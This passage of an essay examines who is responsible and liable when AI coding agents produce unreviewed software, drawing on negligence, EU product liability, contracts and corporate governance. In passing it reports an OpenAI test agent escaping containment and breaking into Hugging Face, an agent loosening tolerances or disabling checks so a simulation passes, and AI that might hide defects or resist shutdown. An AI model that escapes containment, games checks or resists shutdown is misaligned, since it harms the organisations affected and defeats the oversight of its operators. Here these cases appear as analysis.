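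The pilots did make serious mistakes, but the case shows how people focus on the last person to touch the controls and give little attention to those who designed the displays and the training.

In software, the last person involved is often whoever clicks "approve". In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee coding agents, one participant understood the expected output but not all of the code, so he accepted the code and ran the tests. Another accepted code because reproducing the work himself would have taken too long. *Looks Fine to Me* concludes that giving users the final approval is not enough to make them meaningfully responsible.

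Suppliers' contracts also place responsibility on the customer. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's code, has since April 2026 made individual users of its AI features responsible for reviewing, testing and validating the output, according to *Where Accountability Lives* (2026). Its terms for large companies make the customer "solely responsible" for any agent it creates but don't require any checking. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) found that developers commonly own what the agents produce and are accountable for verifying it. Developers may still lack the time or knowledge to do that, even when a contract settles who has to pay or explain.

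Suppose the shop sends its engineer 100 changes a day and each takes ten minutes to read. She would need almost 17 hours to read them all. If a fault gets through and the shop blames her, she is in a moral crumple zone. If instead she has five changes a day, can stop any of them, and approves them unread because she wants to go home, she deserves the blame.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

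People can agree to answer for something before they know how it will turn out. On the Claude Code team, whoever merges a change owns it, under the principle "You land it, you own it" (Wang et al.). Lawyers make a more formal commitment when they sign a court filing, taking personal responsibility for it whatever their AI tools produced.

*From Process to Evidence* (2026) lists what someone using an AI tool may do when checking its work takes a lot of effort. She may turn down the task, do it without the tool, use the tool only for parts she can check, check everything despite the effort, or check what she can and accept the remaining risk. She may not rely on the tool without any verification or review.

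This reply partly succeeds. When she accepts responsibility, everyone knows whom to ask, and she has a reason to take care. Her acceptance also counters the view that an opaque tool excuses its user, which *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) rejects too. But someone who promises to explain a system may still be unable to. If the shop's team lead has "owned" a thousand changes he never read, the director knows whom to ask but may not get an explanation.

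*Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) argues that in high-stakes work, someone would still have to understand the content and accept responsibility for using it, even if AI could check its own output perfectly. A label saying that AI was involved isn't enough, because it doesn't show who understands the result or accepts responsibility for it, as *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) points out.

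Accepting responsibility in advance also counts only to the extent that the person is free to refuse. The lawyer can turn down the work, but an engineer who will lose her job unless she takes responsibility for 100 unread changes a day has only agreed to take the blame for failures she has little control over.

### Whether the mistake was to deploy it

A drunk driver who can't control his car is still to blame for a crash because he chose to drink and then drive. By the same reasoning, a director may be to blame for choosing to run a business on software that nobody could explain.

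Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, make a similar argument about public bodies. They use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility is lost between people and AI systems. They argue that people design such arrangements, which are not an inevitable result of using AI, and that an organisation that permits one is negligent. Zhu and colleagues note that ignorance need not excuse an organisation that had a duty to find out.

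An incident in July 2026 supports this view. During a test of hacking ability at OpenAI, an agent escaped through a previously unknown flaw and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It took about 17,600 actions over several days without a person directing each one. DeBardeleben points out that people at OpenAI had told the agent to pursue advanced attacks, weakened its tendency to refuse, and relied on containment that failed. Those choices count against calling the incident a responsibility gap, even though nobody could have foreseen the agent's exact route.

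Using something nobody understands is not always a fault. Doctors gave patients anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing how they worked, and were right to, because they had good evidence of what the drugs did and watched each patient closely. Similarly, a shop that releases code changes nobody has read may be acting reasonably if it tests them against real orders and can restore yesterday's version within minutes. An insulin pump maker that did the same probably would not be, because it can't undo an overdose.

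People deserve blame for deploying a system without enough evidence that it works, or without a way to stop it and repair the damage. The blame belongs mainly to whoever made that choice, who is rarely the engineer on call. Teams that knowingly put off understanding their code have a weaker excuse than teams that never noticed they didn't understand it, because the former knew about the gap and so met the knowledge condition for responsibility.

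### More decisions than people can understand

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) goes further, arguing that when agents produce decisions faster than people can check them, nobody both authorises and understands each one. This can happen even when the company's procedures work exactly as designed, and better models or more automated tests don't change it.

The premise is sound for a company that merges 17,000 changes a day, as Anthropic did in early September. But the conclusion that responsibility becomes "structurally undefined" is too strong, because it assumes that someone must understand every decision when it is made. A company mostly has to explain the decisions that go wrong. If one change in 1,000 causes a serious failure, it has 17 failures a day to explain, and 17 investigators could do that even if each failure took a whole day. The paper itself lists other options: slowing the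 agents down, letting people own groups of decisions, or accepting the system's autonomy along with the liability for it. The argument does show that, at this volume, a personal signature on a change often doesn't mean the signer understood it, and that understanding will come too late to prevent the harm.

People can be blamed for work they can't verify, though they seem to deserve little praise for it. Someone who asks an agent for a tax calculator and can't tell a good one from a bad one has shown little skill. But they may still have been careless, and carelessness is enough for blame. A shopkeeper who sells an electric blanket he never tested is to blame if he had reason to suspect a fault, even though he gets no credit for its design.

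Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues argued in 2023 that people who use AI for their writing remain open to blame if it goes wrong but deserve less praise if it goes well. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) calls this argument influential. Employees may reasonably dislike being held to this standard, particularly if their employer chose to use AI for them.

### Whether sanctions can steady an AI agent

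The shop's engineer takes care partly because she could lose her job over a bad mistake. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that nothing comparable restrains an AI agent, a difference he calls accountability asymmetry. A company can retrain an agent, restrict its tools or switch it off, but the agent has no career or reputation to protect when it decides what to do. The people and institutions around it bear the consequences of its actions.

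His example is an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation on a supercomputer. It could make the program finish by loosening a tolerance or switching off a diagnostic check, but either might hide a real problem with the physics. A scientist would know that taking such a shortcut could damage her future. An agent may predict the damage to the project and still take the shortcut if its instructions reward finishing strongly enough.

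DeBardeleben considers two objections. The first is that nobody holds an autopilot accountable either, and the law holds its maker and operator responsible instead. He largely agrees, but says that the threat of a lawsuit has to lead to controls before the agent acts, such as limited permissions and independent approval. Otherwise it only determines who pays afterwards. The second is that future AI systems might come to care about their own survival or reputation, so penalties would deter them. He accepts that this is possible but thinks it could backfire, because such a system might hide its defects or resist being shut down.

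The argument holds for deliberate shortcuts, such as rerunning a test until it passes. It matters less for honest mistakes, which probably account for many of the faults in a shop's code. Fear for her job doesn't stop an engineer from misreading the tax rules. Threats also don't always work on people. Extra accountability helped the students in Skitka's experiments but not the professional pilots. And training can make an agent less likely to take shortcuts without giving it anything to lose. So the asymmetry is real, but it doesn't establish that an agent is less reliable than a person on a given task.

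A company can learn less by asking an AI agent about its work than by asking an engineer. When an engineer says she tested the refund code, her boss has some reason to believe her, because lying could end her career. An agent has no career to lose, so the boss needs to see the test results.

### Understanding as a design goal

Zhu and colleagues argue that even if AI produced and checked results more reliably than people could, people would still need to understand things to decide what they want, act effectively, govern themselves together and satisfy their curiosity. Engineers should therefore specify from the start who needs to understand what, and why, just as they specify how fast a program must run. Passing the program's tests wouldn't show that those people had the understanding they needed.

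The shop, for example, might require that two employees can each explain how the system applies the tax rules to checkout, invoices and refunds, and can find the cause of a planted fault within an hour without asking the agent that wrote the code. This would take far less work than having people read every change, and the shop could measure whether it had met the requirement. It would have to repeat the test as agents changed the code and employees left.

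This argument succeeds in showing that understanding is worth having, but not how much a company should spend on it, and Zhu and colleagues tested their approach only on two hypothetical cases. They also make clear that understanding can't by itself give anyone legitimate authority or determine who is liable. An engineer who can explain the double tax perfectly may have no power to order a refund, and if her employer rewards only the number of changes merged, she may never get the time to keep her knowledge current.

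## Who is liable when unreviewed AI work causes harm

A court can order a company to pay for a software failure that nobody can explain. Whether it does depends on who was harmed, what they lost and which law applies.

Suppose the online shop also prints customers' photographs on gift cards and stores the pictures for them. It pays a Californian company $6,000 a year for software that controls which staff can open which files. AI agents write, test and approve all of this vendor's code, as at StrongDM, and no person reads it. After one update, the software stops closing the accounts of people who leave. A contractor the shop dismissed months ago finds he can still log in. He copies customers' names and addresses, then deletes the photographs, which the shop had never backed up. A customer in Munich loses her wedding pictures, and her photographer charges €400 for a new set. The shop takes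 its website down for three days and loses $80,000 in sales.

Both could sue the contractor, who probably can't pay. They and others also have these possible claims:

| Body of law | Who can sue whom | What they must prove | Where the claim may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Customer or shop against vendor | Carelessness caused a loss that the law recognises | A human reviewer might have missed the fault too, and lost sales usually don't count |
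| EU product liability | Customer against vendor | A defect caused the loss of her pictures | It doesn't cover the leaked address or the shop's losses |
| Data protection | Customer against shop, and possibly vendor | A breach of the GDPR caused her damage | The security measures were adequate |
| Contract | Shop against vendor | The vendor broke a promise | The contract caps what the vendor owes |
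| Company law | Vendor's shareholders, on its behalf, against its directors | The directors failed in bad faith to monitor the business | The board had a working system of reports |

### Blaming the AI

The vendor might first argue that its AI agents, not the company, caused the harm. Air Canada made a similar argument in a chatbot case described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). In 2022 the chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could book a full-fare flight for his grandmother's funeral and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards, but the airline required him to apply before flying. It refused the discount, blamed the chatbot and argued that Moffatt should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy. In February 2024 Christopher Rivers, a member of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars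 in damages and fees. Rivers saw no difference between wrong information from a chatbot and on an ordinary web page.

As a small-claims tribunal's decision, *Moffatt* doesn't bind other courts, but it shows one way to recover a purely financial loss, which negligence law often excludes. Moffatt won because the airline had carelessly given him information that it expected him to rely on. If the vendor's sales chatbot had wrongly assured the shop that accounts close as soon as staff leave, the shop could try the same argument.

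Courts elsewhere have also focused on the company behind the software. Two weeks after *Moffatt*, a regional court in Kiel, Germany, held a business-information service responsible for wrongly reporting that a company faced deletion from the commercial register. The service had argued that its software processed the official notices automatically. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let a job applicant pursue a claim that Workday, whose software screens applicants, had acted as the employers' agent. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims over the design of a chatbot app, and the parties later agreed to settle. Neither American ruling decided whether the company was liable.

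The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) now rules out Air Canada's argument by statute. The law covers anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI, so it probably applies to a vendor whose agents wrote its code, even if the finished program contains no AI. The vendor could still argue that:

- it took reasonable care
- its software didn't cause the loss, perhaps because the contractor had also kept a colleague's password
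- nobody could reasonably have foreseen this kind of harm
- somebody else was at fault too, such as the shop, which kept no backup
- some other defence applies, for example that the claim came too late.

A claimant can receive less if the claimant or a third party was partly at fault. If a jury found the shop 30% to blame for its lost sales, the shop could recover at most $56,000 of its $80,000. In August 2025 a Miami jury divided the blame for a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, assigning about two thirds to the driver, who had been reaching for his phone, and one third to Tesla.

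The law bars a company from arguing that the AI acted by itself, but allows the similar argument that the company couldn't have foreseen what the AI would do. Whether that second argument succeeds depends largely on how precisely a court describes the harm. Nobody at the vendor foresaw this particular fault, but courts usually ask whether a company could have foreseen the general kind of harm, and former staff who can still log in are one of the best-known dangers in access control.

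AB 316 probably changes little in practice. The California Senate Judiciary Committee found no example of a defendant who had won with the autonomy defence, and one group that supported the bill accepted that it doesn't make a plaintiff's case easier to prove. Two business groups feared it would exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The enacted text still allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, which should address most of that concern.

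### Reasonable care when nobody looked

To win in negligence, a claimant must show that the vendor owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused a loss the law recognises. No general rule requires a person to read code. The court asks what a reasonably careful company would have done. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed one version of this test as a formula. A company is careless if it skips a precaution for which:

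*B* < *P* × *L*

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is how much it would reduce the probability of harm, and *L* is the size of the loss.

Suppose the vendor makes 200 changes a year to the part of its program that decides who gets in. An engineer who costs $100 an hour would need half an hour to read each one, so reading them all would cost $10,000. After AI review, there is still a 1.2% chance that one of the changes will cause a serious breach during the year. A breach would cost $2 million, so the expected loss is $24,000.

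If the engineer would catch two thirds of the faults that the AI reviewers miss, reading the changes prevents $16,000 of expected loss, and skipping it is careless. If she would catch only a fifth, reading the changes prevents $4,800, and skipping it is reasonable.

Courts rarely do this calculation, and nobody would know the figures so exactly. But the formula shows that the two sides would argue about how much a person adds after the machines have finished. A vendor would have evidence to offer if it had tested its engineers and its AI reviewers on planted faults, but not if it had dropped human review because everyone was busy. The answer can also differ within one product, since reading 5,000 changes to the colours and wording of the login page would cost $250,000 and prevent almost no harm.

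The vendor could cite, as evidence of reasonable care, that most of its competitors no longer read their code either, but common practice doesn't settle the question. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that they could have avoided if they had carried working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Hand, who also wrote that decision, still held the owner liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

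By that reasoning, skipping human review can be careless even if it is common. A company could also be careless if it relied on one tired engineer when cheap, reliable AI review was available. At present, a vendor that has nobody read its security code would have to justify that decision. Claude Code's team still requires a person to approve changes to billing, and the shop's lawyer would ask why the vendor took less care over who can open customers' files.

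The customer must also prove that the missing human review caused the harm. If tests show that engineers catch 40% of faults like this one, a reviewer would more likely than not have missed it. A claim based on the missing review would then fail, even if skipping the review was careless. The customer would have a stronger claim based on a different omission, such as the failure to test whether a departed employee could still log in.

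Another problem for the shop is that its lost sales are a purely financial loss. In most common-law countries, a claimant can't recover such losses in negligence unless the defendant had taken on some special responsibility towards her. Without this rule, the shop's delivery firm and card printer might also sue over the same three days. The customer's position is less clear, because courts disagree about whether deleted files count as damaged property.

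### Software as a product in the EU

The customer in Munich has a simpler claim under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026 and replaces a 1985 directive designed for physical goods. Liability is strict, so she only has to prove that the product was defective and that she suffered damage because of the defect.

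The directive expressly treats software as a product, and its recitals include software that runs in the cloud. Whoever develops the software counts as its manufacturer, whether people or agents wrote the code. So does a company that sells someone else's AI agent under its own brand, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially. If the vendor had built a hobbyist's free code into its product, the vendor, not the hobbyist, would be liable for that code.

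A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. When the whole purpose of a product is to prevent harm, a court must consider any failure to do so. Access-control software that admits a dismissed contractor will be hard to defend on this point. The vendor can't reduce what it owes the customer by blaming the contractor, although it could if the customer herself had been at fault. Manufacturers are also liable for defects in updates they control and for failing to supply updates needed for safety, so it doesn't help the vendor that the software was fine when the shop bought it.

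The customer can't see the vendor's code or its agents' logs, and probably couldn't make sense of them. If her claim is plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, and to present it in a form that is easy to understand. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the vendor fails to disclose that evidence
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or
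- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use.

If the case is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult, the customer only has to show that a defect is likely, or that it likely caused her loss. The vendor may rebut any of these presumptions.

These rules reverse the advantage a vendor usually gets when its work is hard to understand. The natural way to rebut a presumption is to explain what happened, which a vendor may be unable to do if its agents did all the work. But the duty to disclose covers only evidence the vendor has. A vendor that deletes its agents' logs every night may have little to hand over, and it is unclear whether a court would treat that as a failure to disclose.

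The vendor could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence depends on what was knowable, so a vendor can't rely on its own decision not to review the update. The defence fails if an ordinary expert who read the update would have spotted the fault. According to the law firm Reed Smith's alert *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Germany is keeping this defence for most products, while Finland will continue to exclude it.

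### What the directive leaves out

The customer can recover the €400 for her new set of pictures. Under the old rules she would have received nothing, because they excluded the first €500 of property damage. That threshold has now been removed (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). If the shop had restored the pictures from a backup for free, she would have had no material loss to claim. Whether she can recover anything for distress depends on national law. Few people would go to court over €400, but a consumer organisation could bring a claim for thousands of customers at once.

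She can't use the directive to claim for her leaked address, because it covers the destruction of data and leaves leaks to data protection law. Under the GDPR, she could claim from the shop, and from the vendor if it handled the data for the shop and broke its own duties. In a 2023 case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage. It also ruled that the organisation must prove its security was adequate, but that a break-in alone doesn't prove the security was inadequate.

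The shop can't recover its $80,000 under the directive, because only people can claim, not companies, and even people can't claim for purely financial loss. A person whose AI agent empties her bank account can't recover her money under it either. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details would bear such losses.

If the shop's photo-storage app counts as a product, the shop is its manufacturer and is itself liable for a defective component it chose to build in. The customer could then sue either the shop or the vendor for the whole €400. If the shop paid, it could normally recover the money from the vendor, unless the vendor was a small business and the shop had waived that right by contract.

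### Which countries have adopted it

Like the Platform Work Directive, this directive depends on national laws to bind private companies. Less than four months before the deadline for those laws, Reed Smith found that Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished. Twelve member states had draft legislation, seven had taken first steps, and the other five, including Spain and Greece, showed no sign of progress.

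Germany has since joined them. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, calls it the first comprehensive revision of German product liability law since 1989. At least four countries have now finished, and perhaps more, since the Netherlands and Slovakia were close in the summer. Austria's justice ministry sent a draft to parliament only in late October, and Januschewsky could find no government bill on 4 December. A customer in Vienna might therefore have to rely on the old Austrian law, under which it was disputed whether software was a product.

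National versions may differ, although the directive is meant to produce uniform rules. The Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding terms for the "excessive difficulties" that trigger the presumption, which could make it easier to claim there. An update to software sold before 9 December may or may not change the software enough to bring it under the new law.

### The liability law Europe dropped

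In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. Claimants would still have had to prove carelessness, but courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that the defendant's fault had led to the AI's output. Unlike the Product Liability Directive, it could have covered financial losses and privacy breaches, and claims by companies as well as people, wherever national law allowed such claims. It is doubtful whether it would have covered the shop's case, because AI wrote the software but the software itself may not contain any AI.

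The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability rules in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. The subject came up again after AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' systems. In a European Parliament debate on 22 October 2026, the Socialist vice-president Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, which people would call "cheap, dangerous junk". She wanted a liability law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the disagreement.

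Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had taken Kokalari's side at a summit in Dublin the week before. But the split isn't purely between left and right. In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, listed the centre-right member Axel Voss among those who see gaps in the law. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

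Kokalari's argument is about preventing harm, and the AI Act may well prevent some. But the Act's fines go to public budgets, so the customer in Munich would receive nothing from them. The charger comparison is partly out of date, since the Product Liability Directive will treat software much like a charger if it injures someone or destroys their property or private data. A narrower gap remains for cases like OpenAI's agent breaking into Hugging Face. The victim was a company, and the agent was still in testing and may not have counted as a product on the market, so Hugging Face would have to rely on ordinary national law.

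### Contracts and the StrongDM analysis

Whether the shop can recover its $80,000 therefore depends mostly on its contract. If the vendor promised a result, such as closing accounts within an hour of an employee leaving, the shop needn't prove the vendor was careless. But software contracts commonly supply the product "as is", exclude lost profits and cap liability at about a year's fees. With a cap of $6,000, the shop could recover at most 7.5% of its loss, and if the contract excludes lost profits, it might recover nothing. Courts generally enforce such terms between businesses, though many make exceptions for fraud or deliberate harm, and courts in some countries also strike out unreasonable terms. The EU directive bars manufacturers from using these clauses against injured people, but that doesn't help the shop.

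Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*, published on the school's website in February 2026, discusses StrongDM and identifies three gaps: nobody knows who is liable for software that no human reviewed or what to disclose about it, and contracts haven't changed to reflect how it was made. According to the analysis, existing law is based on the assumption that someone looked at the work. The analysis also raises the question of who is liable if an access-management system fails: the engineers who designed the process, the AI provider or the company that sold the product.

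In the shop's case, the main defendant is fairly clearly the company that sold the product, under every body of law that offers compensation for the failed update. The engineers' employer would normally be liable for their mistakes. To hold the AI provider liable, a claimant would have to show that the coding agent was defective or that the provider had been careless, and the provider would point out that the seller chose to release the code without reading it.

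People harmed by a product have won damages before without showing what the company did wrong. A Californian waitress did so in 1944, after a Coca-Cola bottle exploded in her hand. But the liability gap is wider in the United States than in Europe, because American courts still disagree about whether software counts as a product under strict liability.

Stanford Law School's argument about disclosure is stronger. A vendor could truthfully tell the shop that agents wrote the software, that other agents tested it, and that it scored above the company's threshold. The shop could not judge this answer, because there is no accepted standard for a good enough score and no established method for auditing such a process. But the claim that no regulatory framework covers this way of making software is too strong, because the EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software regardless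 of who or what writes it. Most of the act applies from December 2027, and it lists access-management software among the products that need stricter checks.

The third gap is accurate as a description of contracts. Vendors use the same disclaimers for unread code that they used when teams of engineers checked every line. But the law does settle who bears the shop's loss under those terms, and it is mostly the shop. Stanford Law School suggests that confident vendors could instead offer a warranty based on satisfaction scores or on how closely their replicas match the real services. It explains that none has done so because insurers have no category for such software and investors would see the new terms as extra liability. A promise about scores would also protect the shop less than it seems to, because the update might have passed every scenario. The shop would do better with a promise about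 the result, such as a fixed payment for every former employee who can still log in after an hour.

### What directors must watch

The customer and the shop generally can't sue the vendor's directors just for supervising the company badly, because the directors owe that duty to the company. The company's shareholders can sue on its behalf. In Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, they would rely on *Caremark* (1996) and the rulings that followed it. Because ordinary carelessness isn't enough, they would have to prove that the directors made no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting important risks, or that they had one and consciously ignored its warnings.

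Such claims usually fail, but they have a better chance when a board neglected the company's central risk. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let a case proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak, because the board had no system for monitoring food safety. In 2021 a Delaware judge let shareholders pursue Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

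Access control is as central to the vendor's business as safe food was to Blue Bell's. Directors who never asked how anyone checks the unread code would risk liability. If they had received regular reports on incidents and tests and acted on the warnings, they would probably not be liable, even though the reports did not mention this fault.

A Delaware statute protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on reports from officers, employees, board committees and carefully chosen experts. An AI agent doesn't fit easily among these people, although a dashboard it maintains might count as a company record. A cautious board would have an officer check the agent's report and present it as her own.

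This protection has limits. In the Centro case of 2011, an Australian court found that directors had breached their duties by approving accounts that classified more than a billion dollars of short-term debt as long-term. Managers and auditors had missed the error too. The court expected the directors to read the accounts and notice an error that large, even if they weren't accountants. If courts took the same approach to software, directors would need to know what the product must never do and ask for evidence that it doesn't do it, but they wouldn't need to read code.

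### Whether an AI can hold office

Delaware requires corporate directors to be natural persons, so an AI system can't join a board there, but the statute is less explicit about officers such as chief executives. Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced in 2025, would bar AI systems from serving as directors, officers or managers. It would also declare them non-sentient and deny them legal personhood. Idaho and Utah had already passed laws against legal personhood for AI.

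The best argument for laws that deny AI systems legal personhood is that a company might otherwise assign its riskiest work to a system with no assets, leaving victims unable to collect damages. Supporters of AI personhood could require each system to carry insurance, but a legislature can require the same of the company that runs it.

A ban on titles has little effect on who makes the decisions. An agent like Seymour Cash, the AI boss of Anthropic's shop, could still set targets and approve discounts while a person was chief executive. HB 469 would also not affect the €400 or $80,000 claims, because the vendor already has human directors and both claims are against the company.

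## How organisations try to keep someone answerable

A court could make the software vendor pay the customer in Munich €400 even if nobody at the vendor found out why former staff could still log in. Companies and regulators therefore also try to ensure that somebody can explain AI-built work and correct it. Most of their methods are older than coding agents, and hardly anyone has measured how well they work for software that nobody reads.

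### Owners of changes

The simplest arrangement is to name one person who must deal with whatever goes wrong. The Claude Code team's version is "You land it, you own it". According to the publisher O'Reilly's summary of a conversation with Cat Wu, who leads the product, the engineer who submits a change owns it from start to finish, including any bugs that appear after release, and shouldn't count on colleagues to catch mistakes. Otherwise, Wu said, junior engineers would submit many changes and senior ones would be overwhelmed by AI-written code without knowing how thoroughly anyone had tested it.

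The rule makes clear who must correct a fault, but the owner can explain the fault only if she understood the change. According to O'Reilly, Anthropic still expects engineers to understand every line an agent writes, "for now", and Wu called this the only way to prevent unknown security holes and respond quickly to incidents. An engineer could meet that standard for her own changes without a mental model of the whole product, but doing so takes more of her time as agents write more.

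Agents can also make it unclear who owns a change. A colleague of Wu's had scheduled a Claude agent to look for complaints left unanswered for 24 hours, and it fixed a small bug that Wu had introduced. Wu found out only when her own Claude noticed. Under the rule, the colleague presumably owns a fix that he may never have looked at.

Many companies keep a file listing which team owns which part of the code, so that each change goes to the right approver. tianpan.co (2026), a personal blog, reports that in some audits about one file in eight had no owner, while overlapping rules sent other changes to several teams. An agent that edits files all over the codebase will run into these problems more often than people who mostly change their own team's code.

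GitHub holds the developer who presses "Merge" accountable, but doing so doesn't show that the developer understands the code. In an anecdote from manager.dev's *The "I don't know, Claude wrote this" pandemic*, a manager asks an engineer a basic question about the architecture of a change that adds over 1,000 lines, and gets the reply in the title. The newsletter, which an AI review company sponsored, insists that the engineer is responsible, which may well be true but doesn't explain the architecture to the manager.

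A May 2026 post on tianpan.co describes how ownership rules can decay. Within weeks of adopting agents, a company has two or three times as many changes waiting for review, and its senior engineers can't keep up. It loosens the ownership file and accepts approval from anyone. Approval from someone who would have missed a bug then counts as much as approval from the engineer who would have caught it. This is a blogger's account rather than a measurement, but it fits Rasmussen's theory of how defences wear away.

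Photoroom, which makes photo-editing software, argues that ownership has to start before coding. By the final review, a finished version exists, and rejecting it feels like slowing everyone down. An owner who can only approve at the end has responsibility without control, as in a moral crumple zone. Photoroom also wants the lessons of a failure to reach someone who can change the process, which the engineer on call often can't.

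### Executives who answer by name

Britain applies a similar idea to the people who run its banks. After the financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) requires a bank to write a statement of responsibilities for each senior manager, assign prescribed responsibilities to particular people and keep records of who held them.

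Banks also draw a map of how these responsibilities fit together. Guidance reproduced by Better Regulation tells firms to check the map whenever they revise a statement. Otherwise a duty could disappear when two managers divide up a job differently.

If a bank breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise the manager in charge of that area, but it has to show that she didn't take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position. She therefore can't escape a penalty just by saying she didn't know, which gives her a reason to ask questions in advance.

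The failure of a computer migration at the bank TSB resembles the problem of unread software. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new system that a sister company had built. Many customers couldn't get into their accounts, and normal service didn't return until December. TSB paid £32.7 million in compensation and was later fined £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 because he hadn't done enough to make sure that the supplier was ready. Abarca had accepted assurances without enough evidence, though nobody expected him to read the code. An executive who accepts an AI agent's statement that all tests passed could make the same mistake.

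Customers got their compensation from the bank, not from Abarca's fine. It is also hard to tell whether the regime makes managers more careful. In a 2020 evaluation by the PRA, nearly all the firms surveyed said it had improved people's behaviour, but they were answering their own regulator. Regulators have fined few senior managers under the regime.

The regime is also expensive to run, and in July 2025 the British government began consulting on changes intended to halve the burden. Managers have an incentive to collect documents showing that they took reasonable steps. An AI agent could produce many such documents every week, and a manager could sign them all without learning anything about the system.

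### Dividing the duties

A single owner often has a conflict of interest, because the person who wants to release a product also judges whether it is safe. Banks try to deal with this through control functions, such as risk management and internal audit. The Bank for International Settlements defines these functions as having a responsibility "independent from management".

The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI divides the work in a similar way. It is voluntary, and this part covers only the developers of models that could cause harm on a very large scale, which the code calls systemic risk. Measure 8.1 separates four duties:

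| Duty | What the holder does | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Manages the risk and responds to serious incidents | The head of research or of a product |
| Support and monitoring | Helps to assess the risk and watches whether safeguards work | A chief risk officer who runs neither research nor products |
| Oversight | Supervises how the company manages the risk | A committee of the board |
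| Assurance | Checks independently whether all this is adequate | Internal or outside auditors |

The European Commission published a report on how to interpret these duties in October 2026. It concentrates on Measure 8.1 because developers most need clarification there. It bases its interpretation on the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding law and the purpose of the rule, and adds a detailed checklist. A developer must describe in its safety framework who holds each duty. It must also give the holders enough resources, including the computing power a monitor would need to rerun a doubtful test.

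When duties are divided, officials know whom to question, and someone inside the company can object to a release without missing her own sales target. The arrangement doesn't compensate anyone. The report draws on good practice in other safety-critical industries, but a legal analysis can't show that dividing duties makes AI models safer.

Dividing duties becomes a formality if everyone relies on the same evidence. Suppose an AI agent tests a model and writes a report, and the owner, the risk officer, the auditor and the committee each approve the release after reading it. All four approvals then depend on one check. The auditor, at least, should draw her own sample of the raw results. A checklist may not reveal the problem, because it is easier to confirm that each duty is assigned to someone than that those people ever disagree.

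Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, run its own evaluations and request corrections. But Martino Lena (2026) objects in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that developers still decide what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. The gap may be narrower than she suggests, because developers who sign the code must specify their criteria for acceptable risk. Even so, an official can know who chose a criterion without knowing which stricter ones the company rejected.

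### Approving the intention

People can also focus on what a change should achieve and approve that before an agent starts work. In Anthropic's guidance for software teams, AI reviewers check every pull request, and people consider whether the change does what the plan intended and whether the risk is acceptable. The guidance still requires approval from the code's owner. Google Cloud describes a team that stopped arguing about style in disposable AI-written code and now reviews "architectural blueprints". The team's reviewers can approve a change on condition that it passes its tests, to avoid 12-hour delays between time zones.

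For the gift-card repair, the online shop might approve three criteria:

- A £20 gift card costs the customer £20.
- The shop taxes an order paid for with the card once.
- A refund includes any tax the customer paid.

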